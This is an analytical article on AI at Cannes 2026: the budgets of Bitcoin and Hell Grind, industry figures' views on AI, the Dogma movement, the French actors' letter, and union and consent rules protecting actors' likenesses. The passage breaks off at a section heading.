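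North America matters most for a film of this size. Screen Daily had reported that Warner Bros Clockwork was in talks for both *Brigands* and *Bitcoin*. Clockwork then bought *Brigands* for a sum in the mid-teen millions. CinemaChords' account of that sale does not mention *Bitcoin*, which apparently still has no distributor in North America.

If Clockwork or someone else paid $15 million for *Bitcoin*, the producers would still need to recover $55 million from other countries and later sales. The film would therefore remain a large financial risk even if AI did everything Kavanaugh claimed.

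If *Bitcoin* failed to sell, distributors might have had reasons other than its use of AI. The film portrays living people, including Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Eric Trump, and Ruimy asked which studio would want to take it on. Distributors were also deciding before the artists had finished the images. A distributor who liked the script and the cast could reasonably wait to see whether the Antarctica scenes looked real.

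### What *Hell Grind* cost

Higgsfield's *Hell Grind* is a more extreme case because it has no filmed actors, sets or locations. Four street thieves botch a heist and open a portal to the underworld, and the film follows them through a Tibetan temple and feudal Japan. A team of 15 made it, mostly in Almaty, Kazakhstan, by prompting AI models. Mashrabov said that the film cost less than $500,000 and that a comparable conventional film would cost about $50 million.

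These widely reported figures all come from Higgsfield. Screen Daily attributed them to the company in its coverage of a preview on 16 May. JoBlo's *The explosive trailer for Hell Grind presents the first sci-fi heist film* printed them with the first trailer and added that $400,000 went on computing. The company gave the same breakdown at an event the following week, according to Chang's *ByteDance AI films shake up Cannes as TikTok owner challenges Hollywood norms*. No outsider seems to have examined the accounts. The film's reported length also varies, from "80+ minutes" in JoBlo's article to 95 minutes elsewhere.

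Higgsfield was unusually open about how much material it threw away. For the first 25 minutes, the team generated 16,181 clips and used 253 shots, an average of one for every 64 attempts. Mashrabov said scenes with several characters could need hundreds of attempts before everyone stood in the right place and the action worked, and he compared the experience to playing a slot machine.

Each prompt produced about 15 seconds of video, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. The 16,181 clips would last about 67 hours. If the rest of the film needed attempts at the same rate, the team generated more than 250 hours of video for a 95-minute film. A conventional shoot can also produce hundreds of hours of footage.

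These numbers allow a rough check on the computing bill. Seedance 2.0, the ByteDance model that generated most of the film, costs $9 per minute of video with sound, according to the Miami Herald's *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads*. Jason Zada, a director using Seedance for a horror film, estimated $5 for 15 seconds in high definition, or $20 per minute. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC put the cost of the first 25 minutes of *Hell Grind* at up to $69,000. The table assumes that every clip lasted 15 seconds and that the whole film needed attempts at the same rate as the opening.

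| Basis for the estimate | First 25 minutes | All 95 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $9 per minute of generated video | $36,000 | $138,000 |
| KOCPC's figure | up to $69,000 | up to $262,000 |
| Zada's $5 per 15-second clip | $81,000 | $307,000 |

All three estimates are below the $400,000 that Higgsfield reported, but the gap is plausible because the team may have needed more attempts later in the film and also used other AI tools. Higgsfield therefore doesn't appear to have understated the computing bill. However, the team worked on Higgsfield's own platform, and the company has not said whether the $400,000 is what it paid for computing or what it would have charged a customer.

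### What the budget leaves out

After computing costs, less than $100,000 remains for everything else. Split among 15 people, that is at most $6,700 each, which might be fair pay for two weeks' work, but the two weeks cover only what JoBlo calls the "generation window". Mashrabov told Screen Daily that the film-makers had been developing the idea and script for several years, and Creative Bloq reported that *Hell Grind* was originally planned as a series. Higgsfield has not said who paid for the earlier work, or whether the budget includes music, sound and its own staff's salaries.

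The two-week claim is just about believable if it covers only generating the clips. If the whole film needed as many clips per minute as the first 25 minutes, the total would be about 61,500, or roughly 290 a day for each team member. Prompts often ran to 3,000 words, specifying the camera, lens and lighting and forbidding "floating props", so the team must have reused most of the text and run many attempts at once.

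Unpaid or unrecorded work can make almost any AI film look cheap. Prof G Media's *The $2,000 Movie* describes an AI feature about protests in Iran that played at the Tribeca festival in New York. Its maker, Koosha, spent about $2,000 on software subscriptions and computing. He made every frame in a London flat and voiced every character himself, unpaid work that a company making the same film would have to pay someone to do.

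The $50 million comparison has the same weakness as Kavanaugh's $300 million figure. Aitore Zholdaskali, the director of *Hell Grind*, spent ten years getting his first conventional feature made, and no one was going to give him $50 million for this one. With AI, he avoided years of looking for money and made an action fantasy that he could not otherwise have made. This is a better argument for Higgsfield's tools than a saving of $49.5 million, but only if audiences accept the result as a substitute for the expensive film.

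TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 hits Cannes with 95-minute AI film Hell Grind* (2026) quoted Chuck Russell, the director of *The Mask*, who said that *Hell Grind* had made him care about its characters. TechNode did not mention that Russell's new company has a partnership with Higgsfield, which Screen Daily had reported. Critics with no such connection were harsher, as the title of Bleasdale's *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie* shows. He noted that the film's humor includes a robot in drag and a demon that farts.

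Higgsfield doesn't need the film to make money at the box office. In August, after the company had produced a second AI feature, *The Cully Hill Boys*, its representative De Silva said, "We are not in the content creation business", according to TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You*. De Silva feared that studios would see Higgsfield as a competitor if it seemed to be making films for a living. Because the 95-minute film advertises the tools Higgsfield sells, $500,000 is a reasonable price for the company, but an independent producer with a loan to repay can't justify the expense as advertising.

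### Why the festival denied showing it

In the week of the premiere, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that *Hell Grind* was "debuting at the Cannes Film Festival". A Futurism reporter could not find the film on the schedule and asked the organisers. According to Landymore's *Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong*, a spokesperson confirmed that it "was not screened as part of the official Festival de Cannes program" and described the screening as an industry event run by third parties.

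Mashrabov had encouraged the confusion. He wrote on LinkedIn that "we just premiered at Cannes" and described Cannes as the room "where new cinema gets legitimized". The director John Washburn replied that the Cinéma Olympia was just a cinema in the town, and that renting it during the festival was not the same as being selected.

Higgsfield then defended itself by saying it had shown the film at the Marché du Film, which it called an "accredited component of the Cannes ecosystem". The market is part of Cannes, but a paid screening there confers no artistic approval. Only a preview, on 16 May, took place during the market. The full premiere was on 21 May, the day after the market closed. TechNode reported that ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine, hosted the premiere.

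Makers of market films often advertise a screening "in Cannes" when they mean the city rather than the festival. JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes*, by a journalist who accepted an invitation to *Hell Grind*, explains this long-standing trick. Creative Bloq likened it to musicians who rent space in a Glastonbury pub and then let people think they were on the bill at the famous music festival, and found it hard to know how much else to believe.

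The budget could still be accurate despite the misleading claim about a cinema, and the arithmetic above partly supports the computing costs. But a major newspaper printed the wrong story about the cinema even though the festival's schedule was public, and the budget is harder to check because Higgsfield's accounts are private. Bleasdale complained that the *Journal* had relied on a Higgsfield "content lead" instead of talking to the director, and thought the article read like an infomercial. A producer planning a film around the $500,000 figure should ask for invoices to confirm it.

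### ByteDance's other films and the price of Seedance

Two short films made with Seedance had a better claim to a place at Cannes because they had been selected, though for the market and not for the festival's official programme. Chang reported that *The Golden Tomb Seeker* and *Series Tower*, both made by the Chinese platform Chushou AI, were among 21 works that the Marché du Film showed after receiving more than 1,000 submissions.

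ByteDance courted film-makers at Cannes with screenings, a caviar party and private talks about financing AI films, though an unauthorised Seedance clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt had infuriated Hollywood earlier in the year. TechNode reported that the French director Luc Besson was using Seedance to prepare an animated film, *The Furious Five*. His studio would record live performances with an ordinary camera setup, avoiding the expense of a motion-capture studio.

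Kling, another Chinese video model, competed for the same customers. Its makers held a market panel on three films, including *House of David* and *Raphael*, which Kling AI (2026) called South Korea's first full-length feature generated entirely by AI. The panel took place before the premiere of *Hell Grind*, which its promoters called the world's first full-length AI film.

Competition may push prices down further. The Miami Herald reports that Google's Veo costs $24 per minute and ByteDance's Seedance costs $9. Not all film-makers pay the list price. ByteDance gives some independents free monthly credits, so their films can look cheaper than they would be for an ordinary customer. Zada said that ByteDance had quoted major studios $2 million for unrestricted access. That is four times the reported budget of *Hell Grind*, although a studio could spread it over many productions.

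A studio may also refuse to use the cheapest model. Amit Jain, Luma's chief executive, said that Disney would never make the next *Snow White* with a ByteDance model because of geopolitical and copyright risks. Jain sells a rival product, so he has a reason to say this. Still, a producer gains nothing by saving money with ByteDance's Seedance if a cautious American distributor then won't take the film.

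The producers of the animated film *Critterz* planned to premiere it at Cannes as a showcase for OpenAI's video technology, but it missed its debut after OpenAI closed Sora. They spent the festival looking for a distributor and a new AI partner, according to Bloomberg's *AI Film 'Critterz' Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026), and now hope to release the film in early 2027. A production that depends on an online AI model may have to stop and start again with another one if the provider shuts it down. None of the headline savings at Cannes included an allowance for that risk.

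### Who would keep the savings

Saving $3 million on a $10 million film helps its producer most if distributors still guarantee $6 million, but they have no obligation to do so. The buyers at Cannes who wondered whether AI would bring budgets down were presumably hoping for lower prices. If they cut their guarantees in proportion to the new $7 million budget, to $4.2 million, the producer would still have to raise $2.8 million.

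That is less than the original gap of $4 million, but much of the benefit would have gone to the distributors. A producer can keep more of it by hiding how much AI saved, or by spending the savings on making the film look more expensive, as Liman did.

The producers' case also depends on whether people will pay to watch AI films, because a cheap film that nobody wants still loses money, though less than an expensive one. Film Stories' *Cannes 2026 and the unanswered question about AI in cinema* (2026) called this the question that nobody at the festival could answer. *Moses* went to Amazon's subscribers, *Hell Grind* was a promotion, and *Bitcoin* was unfinished, so none of the three had sold a cinema ticket to the public by the end of Cannes.

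### Lighting crews and other jobs

Many film workers fear that cheaper films will be made without them. TechNode wrote that films like *Hell Grind* could displace people in mid- and lower-level production jobs. On *Bitcoin*, this had already happened in the lighting department. Normally a cinematographer decides how a scene should look, and a crew spends hours moving lamps, stands and cables to light it that way. Braham still designed the lighting, but on a computer, so most of that crew wasn't needed.

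The *Bitcoin* producers answered that they had hired plenty of people. Besides the 107 cast members, the film employed 100 crew on the shoot and 54 away from it, numbers TheWrap considered fairly normal for an independent feature. Producer Lawrence Grey said AI "doesn't replace the human component". His colleague Garrett Grant said they had made sure "every crew member is sustained and accounted for", but he didn't explain what that meant for people the production never hired.

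The amount of work is more informative than the number of people. A crew of 100 on a 20-day shoot does 2,000 days of work. If all 55 AI artists worked five days a week for 30 weeks, they would do 8,250 days, or about four times as much. So *Bitcoin* may well have created a lot of employment. But an electrician who has spent 20 years lighting film sets can't easily become an AI artist, and a total that includes both jobs doesn't show the electrician's loss.

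Grey and Erwin also argued that cheaper films would mean more films. This is a good answer to concerns about jobs for a script like *Bitcoin*, because nobody would have made the $300 million conventional version and so no lighting crew lost work on it. It works less well for a production that would have gone ahead anyway. If Amazon would have paid for a conventional *Moses*, AI replaced months of shooting with one week. In that case, the crew in Culver City gained a week's work that might otherwise have gone abroad, but crews elsewhere lost much more. The total amount of work would stay the same only if producers made many more such series and viewers watched them.

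Another difficulty with Erwin's promise to Los Angeles is that if software can generate any location, producers don't need to film in California any more than they need to travel to the desert. They can use any large room, and will look for one where wages are low or the government offers a tax rebate. Liman shot *Bitcoin* in a London car showroom, and most of the *Hell Grind* team worked in Almaty.

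## What film-makers and stars said in public

Reporters at Cannes asked many famous directors and actors about AI, although they have less to fear from it than lighting crews do. Guillermo del Toro and Seth Rogen rejected it. Demi Moore, Peter Jackson and James Gray thought film-makers could live with it, while Steven Soderbergh and Darren Aronofsky were already making films with it.

### Guillermo del Toro's handmade forest

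Del Toro spoke on 12 May, the festival's opening day, after a screening of his restored 2006 fantasy *Pan's Labyrinth*, about a girl with a fascist stepfather in Franco's Spain. TheWrap's *Cannes* (2026) reported that he said the times had made the film more pertinent, because people now hear that resistance is useless and that "art can be done with a fucking app". He didn't name AI there, but in another part of his remarks, which Ebert (2026) transcribed, he said that cinema had saved his life a few times and finished with "fuck A.I."

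Scott Mann had the same words on his pin, but del Toro objects to much more than unlicensed generative AI. He wanted a 3D version of the film for its return to cinemas in October, and his instruction was "Absolutely no goddamn AI", according to Mouriquand (2026), in *Guillermo del Toro*. A vendor would probably call converting a finished film to 3D an assistive job.

Guillermo del Toro said in an interview shortly before the Cannes screening that he believes viewers can sense effort, especially in a world that somebody has built by hand (*Guillermo del Toro returns to Cannes years after 22-minute ovation*, 2026). He finds virtual film-making less interesting because "You're not courting an accident". His crew spent months irrigating a Spanish forest to make it green enough, and planted the ferns themselves.

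An AI vendor could use the same story as a sales pitch. Nobody wanted to finance *Pan's Labyrinth*, a major backer pulled out after del Toro had moved his family to Spain, and forest fires complicated the shoot. Generating the forest would have avoided some of these problems. Del Toro evidently thinks the film would have been worse for it, but he offered no evidence, beyond his own experience, that audiences can tell. Accidents also happen when film-makers use AI. The makers of *Hell Grind* got thousands from their model and threw most of them away.

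He made a better argument in July, at San Diego Comic-Con. "It's not about who gets the job", he said. He worried that a generation might never learn its craft and would lose the history of the medium. This could happen even if AI films looked wonderful. Henry Braham could light *Bitcoin* on a computer because he already knew how to light a real set. Beginners learn that by moving lamps and cables, which his production mostly did without. If enough productions do the same, it is hard to see how new cinematographers will learn to light a set.

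### Seth Rogen on writing

Rogen was in Cannes with *Tangles*, a hand-drawn animated film about a woman whose mother has Alzheimer's. When a journalist from Brut (2026) asked him about AI in film-making, he talked mostly about scripts. He said that people whose instinct is to use AI instead of going through the process shouldn't be writers, because they aren't writing. TheWrap's *Seth Rogen Blasts ‘Stupid Dog S–t’ AI Films* (2026) also quotes him saying "I like writing" to explain why he doesn't want a tool that would make him write less.

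Producers such as Jon Erwin and Ryan Kavanaugh welcome anything that shortens the months of work on a film. Rogen thinks doing that work is what makes somebody a writer. A writer who struggles with a scene may discover that it should be about something else, and would miss that by asking a model for the finished scene.

This objection is narrower than it sounds. Alan Pao, whose company NewHollywood.com organised the yacht party that Erwin attended, is testing a screenwriting tool on his own script. He told TheWrap that it mostly gives him feedback on what he has written, so he is still going through the process. *Playdate* avoided a reshoot to remove five swear words, and few film-makers would call such a reshoot an essential part of their art. Rogen can also afford to write for pleasure, but a studio that wants a cheap script won't care much whether the writer enjoyed the work.

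### The Dogma films

Five Danish film-makers turned a similar belief into rules when they launched the Dogma 25 movement at Cannes in 2025. It came thirty years after Lars von Trier and Thomas Vinterberg started Dogme 95, an earlier attempt to strip film-making down. In their manifesto, which The Film Stage (2025) printed, the five film-makers promised to stand up for "the flawed, distinct, and human imprint" against formulaic films based on algorithms.

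A director who obeys the ten rules can hardly use AI, although it doesn't appear in any of them. The director must write the script by hand and keep the internet out of all creative work, which excludes online models such as Seedance. The crew must shoot where the story takes place, so generated locations such as Doug Liman's Antarctica aren't allowed. Visual dubbing would presumably break the rule against manipulating faces, which allows exceptions only when the story requires them.

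In May 2026, five more directors, including Tom Tykwer and İlker Çatak, announced a German Dogma group at Cannes. Screen Daily (2026) described Dogma as a counter-movement to AI and reported that Mia Bays of the British Film Institute is planning a UK edition.

The German producers have the same money problems as the people who visited the AI vendors. X Filme Creative Pool's *The Dogma 25 Movement Reaches Germany* says productions are getting more expensive and financing more complicated. Dogma's solution is to make smaller films. By May 2025, the Danish directors had raised about $1.5 million for each of their films, roughly 2% of the budget of *Bitcoin*. Smaller films may protect a director's independence, but they do little for film crews. Dogma's rules allow ten people behind the camera, while Liman employed 100 crew on his shoot.

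Not all of Dogma's supporters avoid AI elsewhere. Netflix, which had just bought Ben Affleck's InterPositive, is co-financing the Nordic films, though the rules forbid it to demand changes to their content. Tykwer's most recent film and one of the three that Flawless plans to release with visual dubbing are both called *The Light*. If they are the same film, software will alter his actors' mouths while he prepares another film under a rule that forbids this.

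The movement is producing films. In October, Cineuropa's *Trine Dyrholm, Christian Slater and Dree Hemingway star* (2026) reported on its second Danish film, Jesper Just's *Incidents of Intimacy*.

### The French actors' letter

Far more performers had spoken up before the festival. About 4,000 signed an open letter about AI on 23 February, three days before the Césars, the French film awards. Bérénice Bejo, Léa Drucker and Swann Arlaud were among the first signatories. English-language reports, such as Dawn's *French cinema stars warn AI is ‘plundering’ industry* (2026), highlighted the letter's most violent images, including its description of AI as a "devouring hydra".

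The full French text of the letter, in Adami's *IA : 4000 comédiennes et comédiens tirent la sonnette d'alarme* (2026), is more moderate. Adami, which manages performers' rights in France, supported the letter. The signatories call AI extraordinarily valuable for some trades in the same sentence that mentions the hydra. They want a law that would let AI coexist with artists' work and respect artists' rights, not a ban.

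They also say that a large French company making a commercial offered an actor €250 to use the actor's image through AI instead of filming for two days. The company did ask permission, as Flawless's A.R.T. is supposed to ensure companies do, but the signatories think many lesser-known performers can't afford to say no. They complain separately about people who clone actors' voices without asking.

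The letter calls all this *pillage*, or plunder. Critics of generative AI use similar language about how companies build their models. Companies train a model by adjusting it to match patterns in a huge collection of existing pictures, recordings or texts. If a company never asked the people who made them, it is selling a product that depends on their unpaid work and may compete with them for jobs. Film Stories objected to all AI footage on these grounds, writing that it exists only because the software synthesises images taken without their creators' consent.

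A company could answer the charge of plunder by paying for its training material or, like Affleck, filming its own. But Rogen would be no happier with a licensed scriptwriting model than with an unlicensed one, because licensing doesn't address the objection of people who want to do the work themselves.

Thierry Frémaux, the festival's artistic director, also asked for a law. The day before the opening, he joked that he had heard James Cameron used special effects on *Avatar*. He then said the festival stood with artists, screenwriters, actors, voice actors and anyone whose job AI could harm. "It requires legislation. We need to control this," he said, according to Newsday. He didn't say what the law should forbid.

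Frémaux supported artists but did not keep AI out of the festival, which had just taken Meta as a partner. He introduced his friend del Toro at the *Pan's Labyrinth* screening. A few days later the festival presented Soderbergh's documentary, which includes AI images, in the official selection.

### What Demi Moore said next

On the day that del Toro complained of being told not to resist, Moore, a member of the main Competition jury, said that fighting AI was "a battle that we will lose". Answering a question at the jury's press conference, she said it would be more valuable to find ways to work with AI.

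No Film School's *Demi Moore and Paul Laverty Clash Over AI at Cannes* reports that *Variety* also asked whether enough was being done to regulate AI, and that Moore seemed uneasy. She said she didn't know whether the industry was doing enough to protect itself, but was inclined to say "probably not".

Several accounts left out Moore's doubt about protection. TheWrap's report on curiosity replacing fear quoted only her comment about a lost battle, which it called "a rather innocent remark". The festival's own summary also omitted the doubt and reported her as saying that fighting AI "totally" was "probably a lost cause" (Festival de Cannes, 2026). Both accounts made her sound more relaxed than she was.

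TheWrap's *Demi Moore Thinks Hollywood Must Find Ways to Work With AI* (2026) includes the doubt, but also mixes in a remark about artists censoring themselves. Ebert and Screen Daily place that remark in the discussion of politics, so it probably was not about AI.

Moore added that there was nothing to fear, because true art "comes from the soul" and no technical process can recreate that. Del Toro would agree about the soul but doesn't find it reassuring, and the French letter suggests why. The company that offered €250 for an actor's image wanted it for a commercial, which can presumably sell products without being true art. Even if AI never makes great art, it may still take the ordinary jobs that actors live on between better ones.

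Paul Laverty, a fellow juror who writes Ken Loach's films, then asked who owns AI. He named the investor Peter Thiel and said that "tech-bro billionaires" shouldn't dictate how people live. He also mentioned the strain data centres put on water supplies and wanted AI to be more transparent and democratic. No Film School called the exchange a clash, though Moore had just said that protections were probably inadequate. They disagreed about what to do next. Moore wanted artists to learn to work with AI, while Laverty wanted the public to have some control over the companies first. Paying actors and artists for training data wouldn't satisfy him, because the same few companies would still own the models.

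### Peter Jackson and James Gray

Jackson, who received an honorary Palme d'Or, said the next day that he didn't dislike AI at all and that to him it was "just a special effect". According to DW's *Cannes moments*, he expected some films made with it to be great and others to be "crap".

The A.V. Club's *Ruin a Beatles documentary with AI?* (2026) reports that he accepted AI provided film-makers respected the relevant rights, a condition the short quotations leave out. On those terms he was open to bringing back dead actors if the guardians of their legacy agreed. His position is close to Mann's and would permit uses of AI that many actors dislike. Earlier in 2026, the first look at an AI version of the late Val Kilmer caused another argument, although his family had consented.

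Comparing AI to special effects makes sense for the backgrounds in *Bitcoin*, because audiences have long accepted digital landscapes and most don't ask which software drew them. The comparison is a weaker answer to the charge of plunder, since an effects artist can model a monster without first training a computer on other artists' work.

James Cameron and George Miller have expressed similar views, and Film Stories noted that both are veterans who are less exposed to job losses. Jackson is also a veteran, which may make it easier for him to be calm. But del Toro is a veteran too, with Oscars and a career that AI is unlikely to end, so seniority can't fully explain why he and Jackson differ.

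According to The A.V. Club, Jackson's audience was subdued, while del Toro's had been rapturous. Del Toro was speaking at a twentieth-anniversary screening of *Pan's Labyrinth*, where the audience was probably readier than most to cheer him, whatever he said. But Jackson was also speaking at an event about his own work, so his admirers might have been expected to cheer too.

James Gray, whose family drama *Paper Tiger* screened at the festival, told AP that he wasn't worried. He thought AI could sometimes be very helpful, but that it would not come close to the human soul in our lifetimes or our children's. He advised young people to study the humanities and read Tolstoy. His prediction, like Moore's, is about art, so it is less reassuring for young people in technical jobs such as lighting.

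### Steven Soderbergh's Lennon documentary

*John Lennon: The Last Interview* is built around a conversation that Lennon and Yoko Ono had with a San Francisco radio crew on 8 December 1980, hours before Lennon was murdered. Only audio of the conversation exists, so Soderbergh covered most of the 97 minutes with photographs, old footage and new interviews with three of the radio crew. He had no obvious pictures for the passages where the couple discuss ideas, which make up about ten minutes of the film, so he used Meta's AI tools for those.

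Associated Press' *Steven Soderbergh used AI in a documentary about John Lennon* (2026) reports that the film contains no deepfakes of Lennon. The AI images are mostly fantasies, such as a black rose that turns into a Busby Berkeley dance pattern. Stephen Follows, however, described the result as generated video of Lennon and Ono. MusicRadar's *I asked Sean and he said, ‘Oh, he would’ve wanted to engage’* reports that Soderbergh consulted Lennon's son Sean, who thought his father would have been interested in the technology.

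Soderbergh had run short of money. He says in Newswav's *John Lennon documentary director Steven Soderbergh defends using AI-generated scenes in film* that Meta wanted a film-maker to "stress test" some tools, and that it would provide the technology and finish the film if he agreed to be a test case. He had disclosed the use of AI before the festival, in a *Filmmaker Magazine* interview that Salon (2026) criticised, and he called himself "my own whistle blower". This openness was unusual if Mann is right that many users keep quiet about AI.

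In ArtReview's *The Interview*, he said he judges any use of AI by whether it is necessary and whether it is better. He said that without Meta's tools he couldn't have afforded to hire anyone for these sequences, or even to finish the film, so "nobody lost work here". The producers of *Bitcoin* defended their film in much the same way.

But he told ArtReview in the same answer that he could have used archive material instead, though this seemed "really suboptimal". So he needed the tools to make the film he preferred, but perhaps not to finish a film. The lack of money for animators also depended on what Meta chose to offer. A sponsor that wanted to help the film and had no software to test could have paid people to draw the sequences.

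Soderbergh gave the most direct answer at Cannes to the charge that AI plunders artists' work. He sees little difference between what AI models do and what he does, since every artist builds on earlier work. He took a lot from John Schlesinger's *Sunday Bloody Sunday* for another recent film, and thinks he owes Schlesinger attribution. That is a fair standard, but it is hard to apply to AI because image models don't normally identify the pictures that shaped a particular result. A director who uses one can't credit their makers as Soderbergh credits Schlesinger. He has also re-edited other directors' films for his own amusement, which he considers fair as long as he takes no money for it, whereas AI companies charge for their models or use them to attract business.

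Most critics thought the sequences failed his second test. Screen Daily's *Uneven Cannes Special Screening* (2026) praised the interview but complained of "egregious AI-created visual ugliness". For instance, the film shows Napoleon when somebody mentions him. Kenigsberg (2026), in *John Lennon*, wrote that many documentary-makers have had to find pictures for a soundtrack, but Soderbergh may be the first to have done it with "technologically trendy clip art". IndieWire's critic gave the film a C and compared the images to AI slop shared on Facebook, according to Rotten Tomatoes.

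TheWrap's *‘John Lennon: The Last Interview’ Review* (2026) was more favorable. It likened the sequences to the surreal animation of *Yellow Submarine* and said they contributed to the film's style. Soderbergh's opponents could also use that comparison, since artists drew *Yellow Submarine*.

Some reviewers cared more about Meta's involvement than about the images. Next Best Picture (2026) objected that listing Meta as a production company in the end credits blurs the line between a film and an advertisement. The A.V. Club called the film an AI sales pitch and guessed that Meta had paid Soderbergh "a ton of money". Soderbergh described receiving tools and help with finishing the film, and there is no public evidence of a personal fee. Meta still got a film by an admired director, in the official selection, to demonstrate its product, whereas Higgsfield had to hire a cinema in town for *Hell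 Grind*.

Soderbergh told the Associated Press that he didn't yet know where his own line on AI was. He was waiting for someone with "a certain amount of creative credibility" to go much further with it, so that people could see how audiences reacted.

### Darren Aronofsky's American Revolution

Aronofsky, the director of *Black Swan*, had arguably done so already. His studio, Primordial Soup, has been releasing *On This Day… 1776*, a series of short films about the American Revolution made entirely with AI. Soderbergh may still have been waiting because the films are short. TheWrap described the creative community's reaction to the series as "divisive".

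On the market's first Saturday, Aronofsky spoke at its AI summit and dismissed the idea that AI would replace him. "The reality is, storytelling is my art," he said. He added that people would always be able to tell stories and that AI might make it easier.

Rogen also thinks of himself as a storyteller, but he wants to write every line. Aronofsky seems content to let software produce the images as long as he decides the story. A director can work that way and remain the director, but it is harder for the people who would otherwise have appeared in the film. Aronofsky compared his position to a dancer's, but a dancer's art is in the body, and AI can copy a body much more easily than a career as a director.

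## Whether consent tools can protect an actor's likeness

An actor can end up in a scene they never agreed to if the production that hired them alters their performance on set, a company that licensed their digital replica uses it for something else, or a stranger puts their face into a video with a public generator such as Seedance. Flawless designed its consent-recording system, A.R.T., for productions that have hired the actor. It does much less against misuse by licensees or strangers.

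### When the actor works for the production

A.R.T. can prevent careless misuse, in which an editor on deadline alters a line and nobody thinks to tell the actor. It won't stop a production that chooses to override a refusal, and only records the override. If the editor makes the same change with another company's software, A.R.T. may not record anything.

A production can easily use other software, since it already has hours of footage of the actor. Producers can now make a replica from that footage without scanning anyone, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which covers the new SAG-AFTRA contract. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, written for the 2023 contract, describes an employment-based replica as one made with the actor's participation, for instance through a scan on set. The 2026 contract applies the consent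 rules to replicas built from footage, which a producer might have argued were not covered before.

The contract binds the producers who have signed it, whatever software they use. It runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Voting opened on 14 May, during the Cannes market, and 91.42% of votes were in favour, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Turnout was only 19.25%. If a producer breaks the rules, the union can bring a claim, and A.R.T.'s ledger could be useful evidence.

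Producers can digitally alter a performance without asking the actor for fresh consent if they stay within how the scene was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The new contract limits "scripted" to a script that the actor had received by the last day they performed the scene. If that script had "plane" in it and the actor said "train" by mistake, the producer can probably fix the line without asking. If the writer thought of "plane" during editing, the producer can't use a revised script that the actor never saw to avoid asking.

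Actors have less protection when a studio translates a film. Under the 2023 contract, producers could use a replica to dub an actor into another language without consent. The new contract requires consent, but only for films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027. A studio that shoots a film in June 2027 could alter the actors' mouths for a German version two years later without asking them. Flawless could fill this gap by making A.R.T. compulsory for translated films, but customers can skip it.

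Approving individual shots doesn't give an actor control over AI training either. A film actor could decline every altered line in A.R.T., and a studio could still license the same performances to an AI company. If a studio sells an outside company the right to train a public AI model on its films, it must notify the union and discuss the deal if asked, but the actors get no veto. The duty to notify doesn't apply when a studio trains its own model. SAG-AFTRA won more in its 2025 contract for commercials, which requires advertisers to get performers' consent to train AI on the performers' data.

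A producer can also avoid the question of consent by casting a synthetic performer such as Tilly Norwood. Mathis Voche, an entertainment lawyer and producer, raised this possibility in Asia IP's *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt, Val Kilmer... and AI?* (2026). A consent register doesn't help here because there is no actor to ask. The union relies instead on the rule that a synthetic performer must bring "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that bargaining and arbitration would take about a month, and that producers would have to schedule for it. He thought companies' uncertainty about how an arbitrator would rule was "itself a deterrent".

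He is probably right about a studio that has already booked a soundstage and a crew. A month's delay would do less harm to a film with no shoot, like *Hell Grind*. The rule would apply to its makers only if they had signed a union contract, and the union concedes in its FAQ that it can't control companies it doesn't bargain with. Many of the producers at Cannes have no such contract.

### When a licensee goes further than the actor agreed

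Suppose an actor owns a replica of themselves and licenses it to a producer for one film, and the producer then uses it in a sequel. A register could prevent this if the replica never leaves a system that the register controls, because the producer would have to request each new use and the actor could refuse. But if the producer has a copy of the scan, or a model trained on it, the register can only show what the actor agreed to.

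Talent agencies have tried to solve this by keeping the files themselves. The Hollywood agency CAA runs the CAA Vault, which stores scans of its clients' faces and bodies along with recordings of their voices. A studio that wants a high-quality replica can get one with the client's permission. This gives the client some bargaining power as long as the studio needs the scan. But a producer who can build a replica from ordinary footage doesn't need it, and a stranger can start with publicity photographs. Productions also scan extras, who rarely have an agency like CAA to represent them.

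The 2026 contract sets some rules for the files after they leave the actor's control. Producers must give access only to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent copying. A producer who sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer promises in writing to follow the same rules. The union has 21 days to respond to a proposed transfer.

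Before this, the union's FAQ said that anyone who bought a bankrupt studio's replicas would still need members' consent, but warned that bankruptcy law might allow exceptions. The new transfer rule doesn't fully remove this risk, because making the original producer responsible for the buyer's conduct won't help the actor much if that producer no longer exists.

### Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt and Seedance

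On 10 February 2026 the film-maker Ruairí Robinson posted a video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which he said he had made with a two-line prompt in Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator. It got 1.7 million views on X, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood's Latest AI Boogeyman*. Barmack noted in *When Pitt Fought Cruise* (2026) that no agents had negotiated rights and no actors had signed contracts.

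The clip may have required more than a two-line prompt. Kotaku (2026) reported that Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in visual effects, quickly found green-screen footage on Seedance's website of two stuntmen performing the same fight. Peterson suspected that the model had received this footage and pictures of the stars' faces as well as a prompt. If so, the software had put Cruise and Pitt's faces onto two other men's performances, which would be a smaller technical advance but just as bad for the actors.

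How a company can prevent similar clips depends on how Robinson made this one. If users have to supply pictures of an actor's face, the company can block the pictures. IO+ reported that ByteDance disabled uploads of real people's faces for a while. If a model can produce Cruise from his name alone, because its training material included him, the company also has to filter prompts or check the finished video.

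A.R.T. could not have stopped the clip, because Robinson wasn't working on a production that used it and Seedance had no connection to it. Even if Cruise had already recorded his refusal in A.R.T., the video would still have come out. A register could prevent such a video only if the generator's operator agreed to check the register before producing a recognisable face. Flawless announced no such agreement at Cannes.

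Scott Mann replies that he also opposes unlicensed generators. This is a fair defence of Flawless, but it doesn't help an actor whose face is already on X.

### Why the studios got further than the actors

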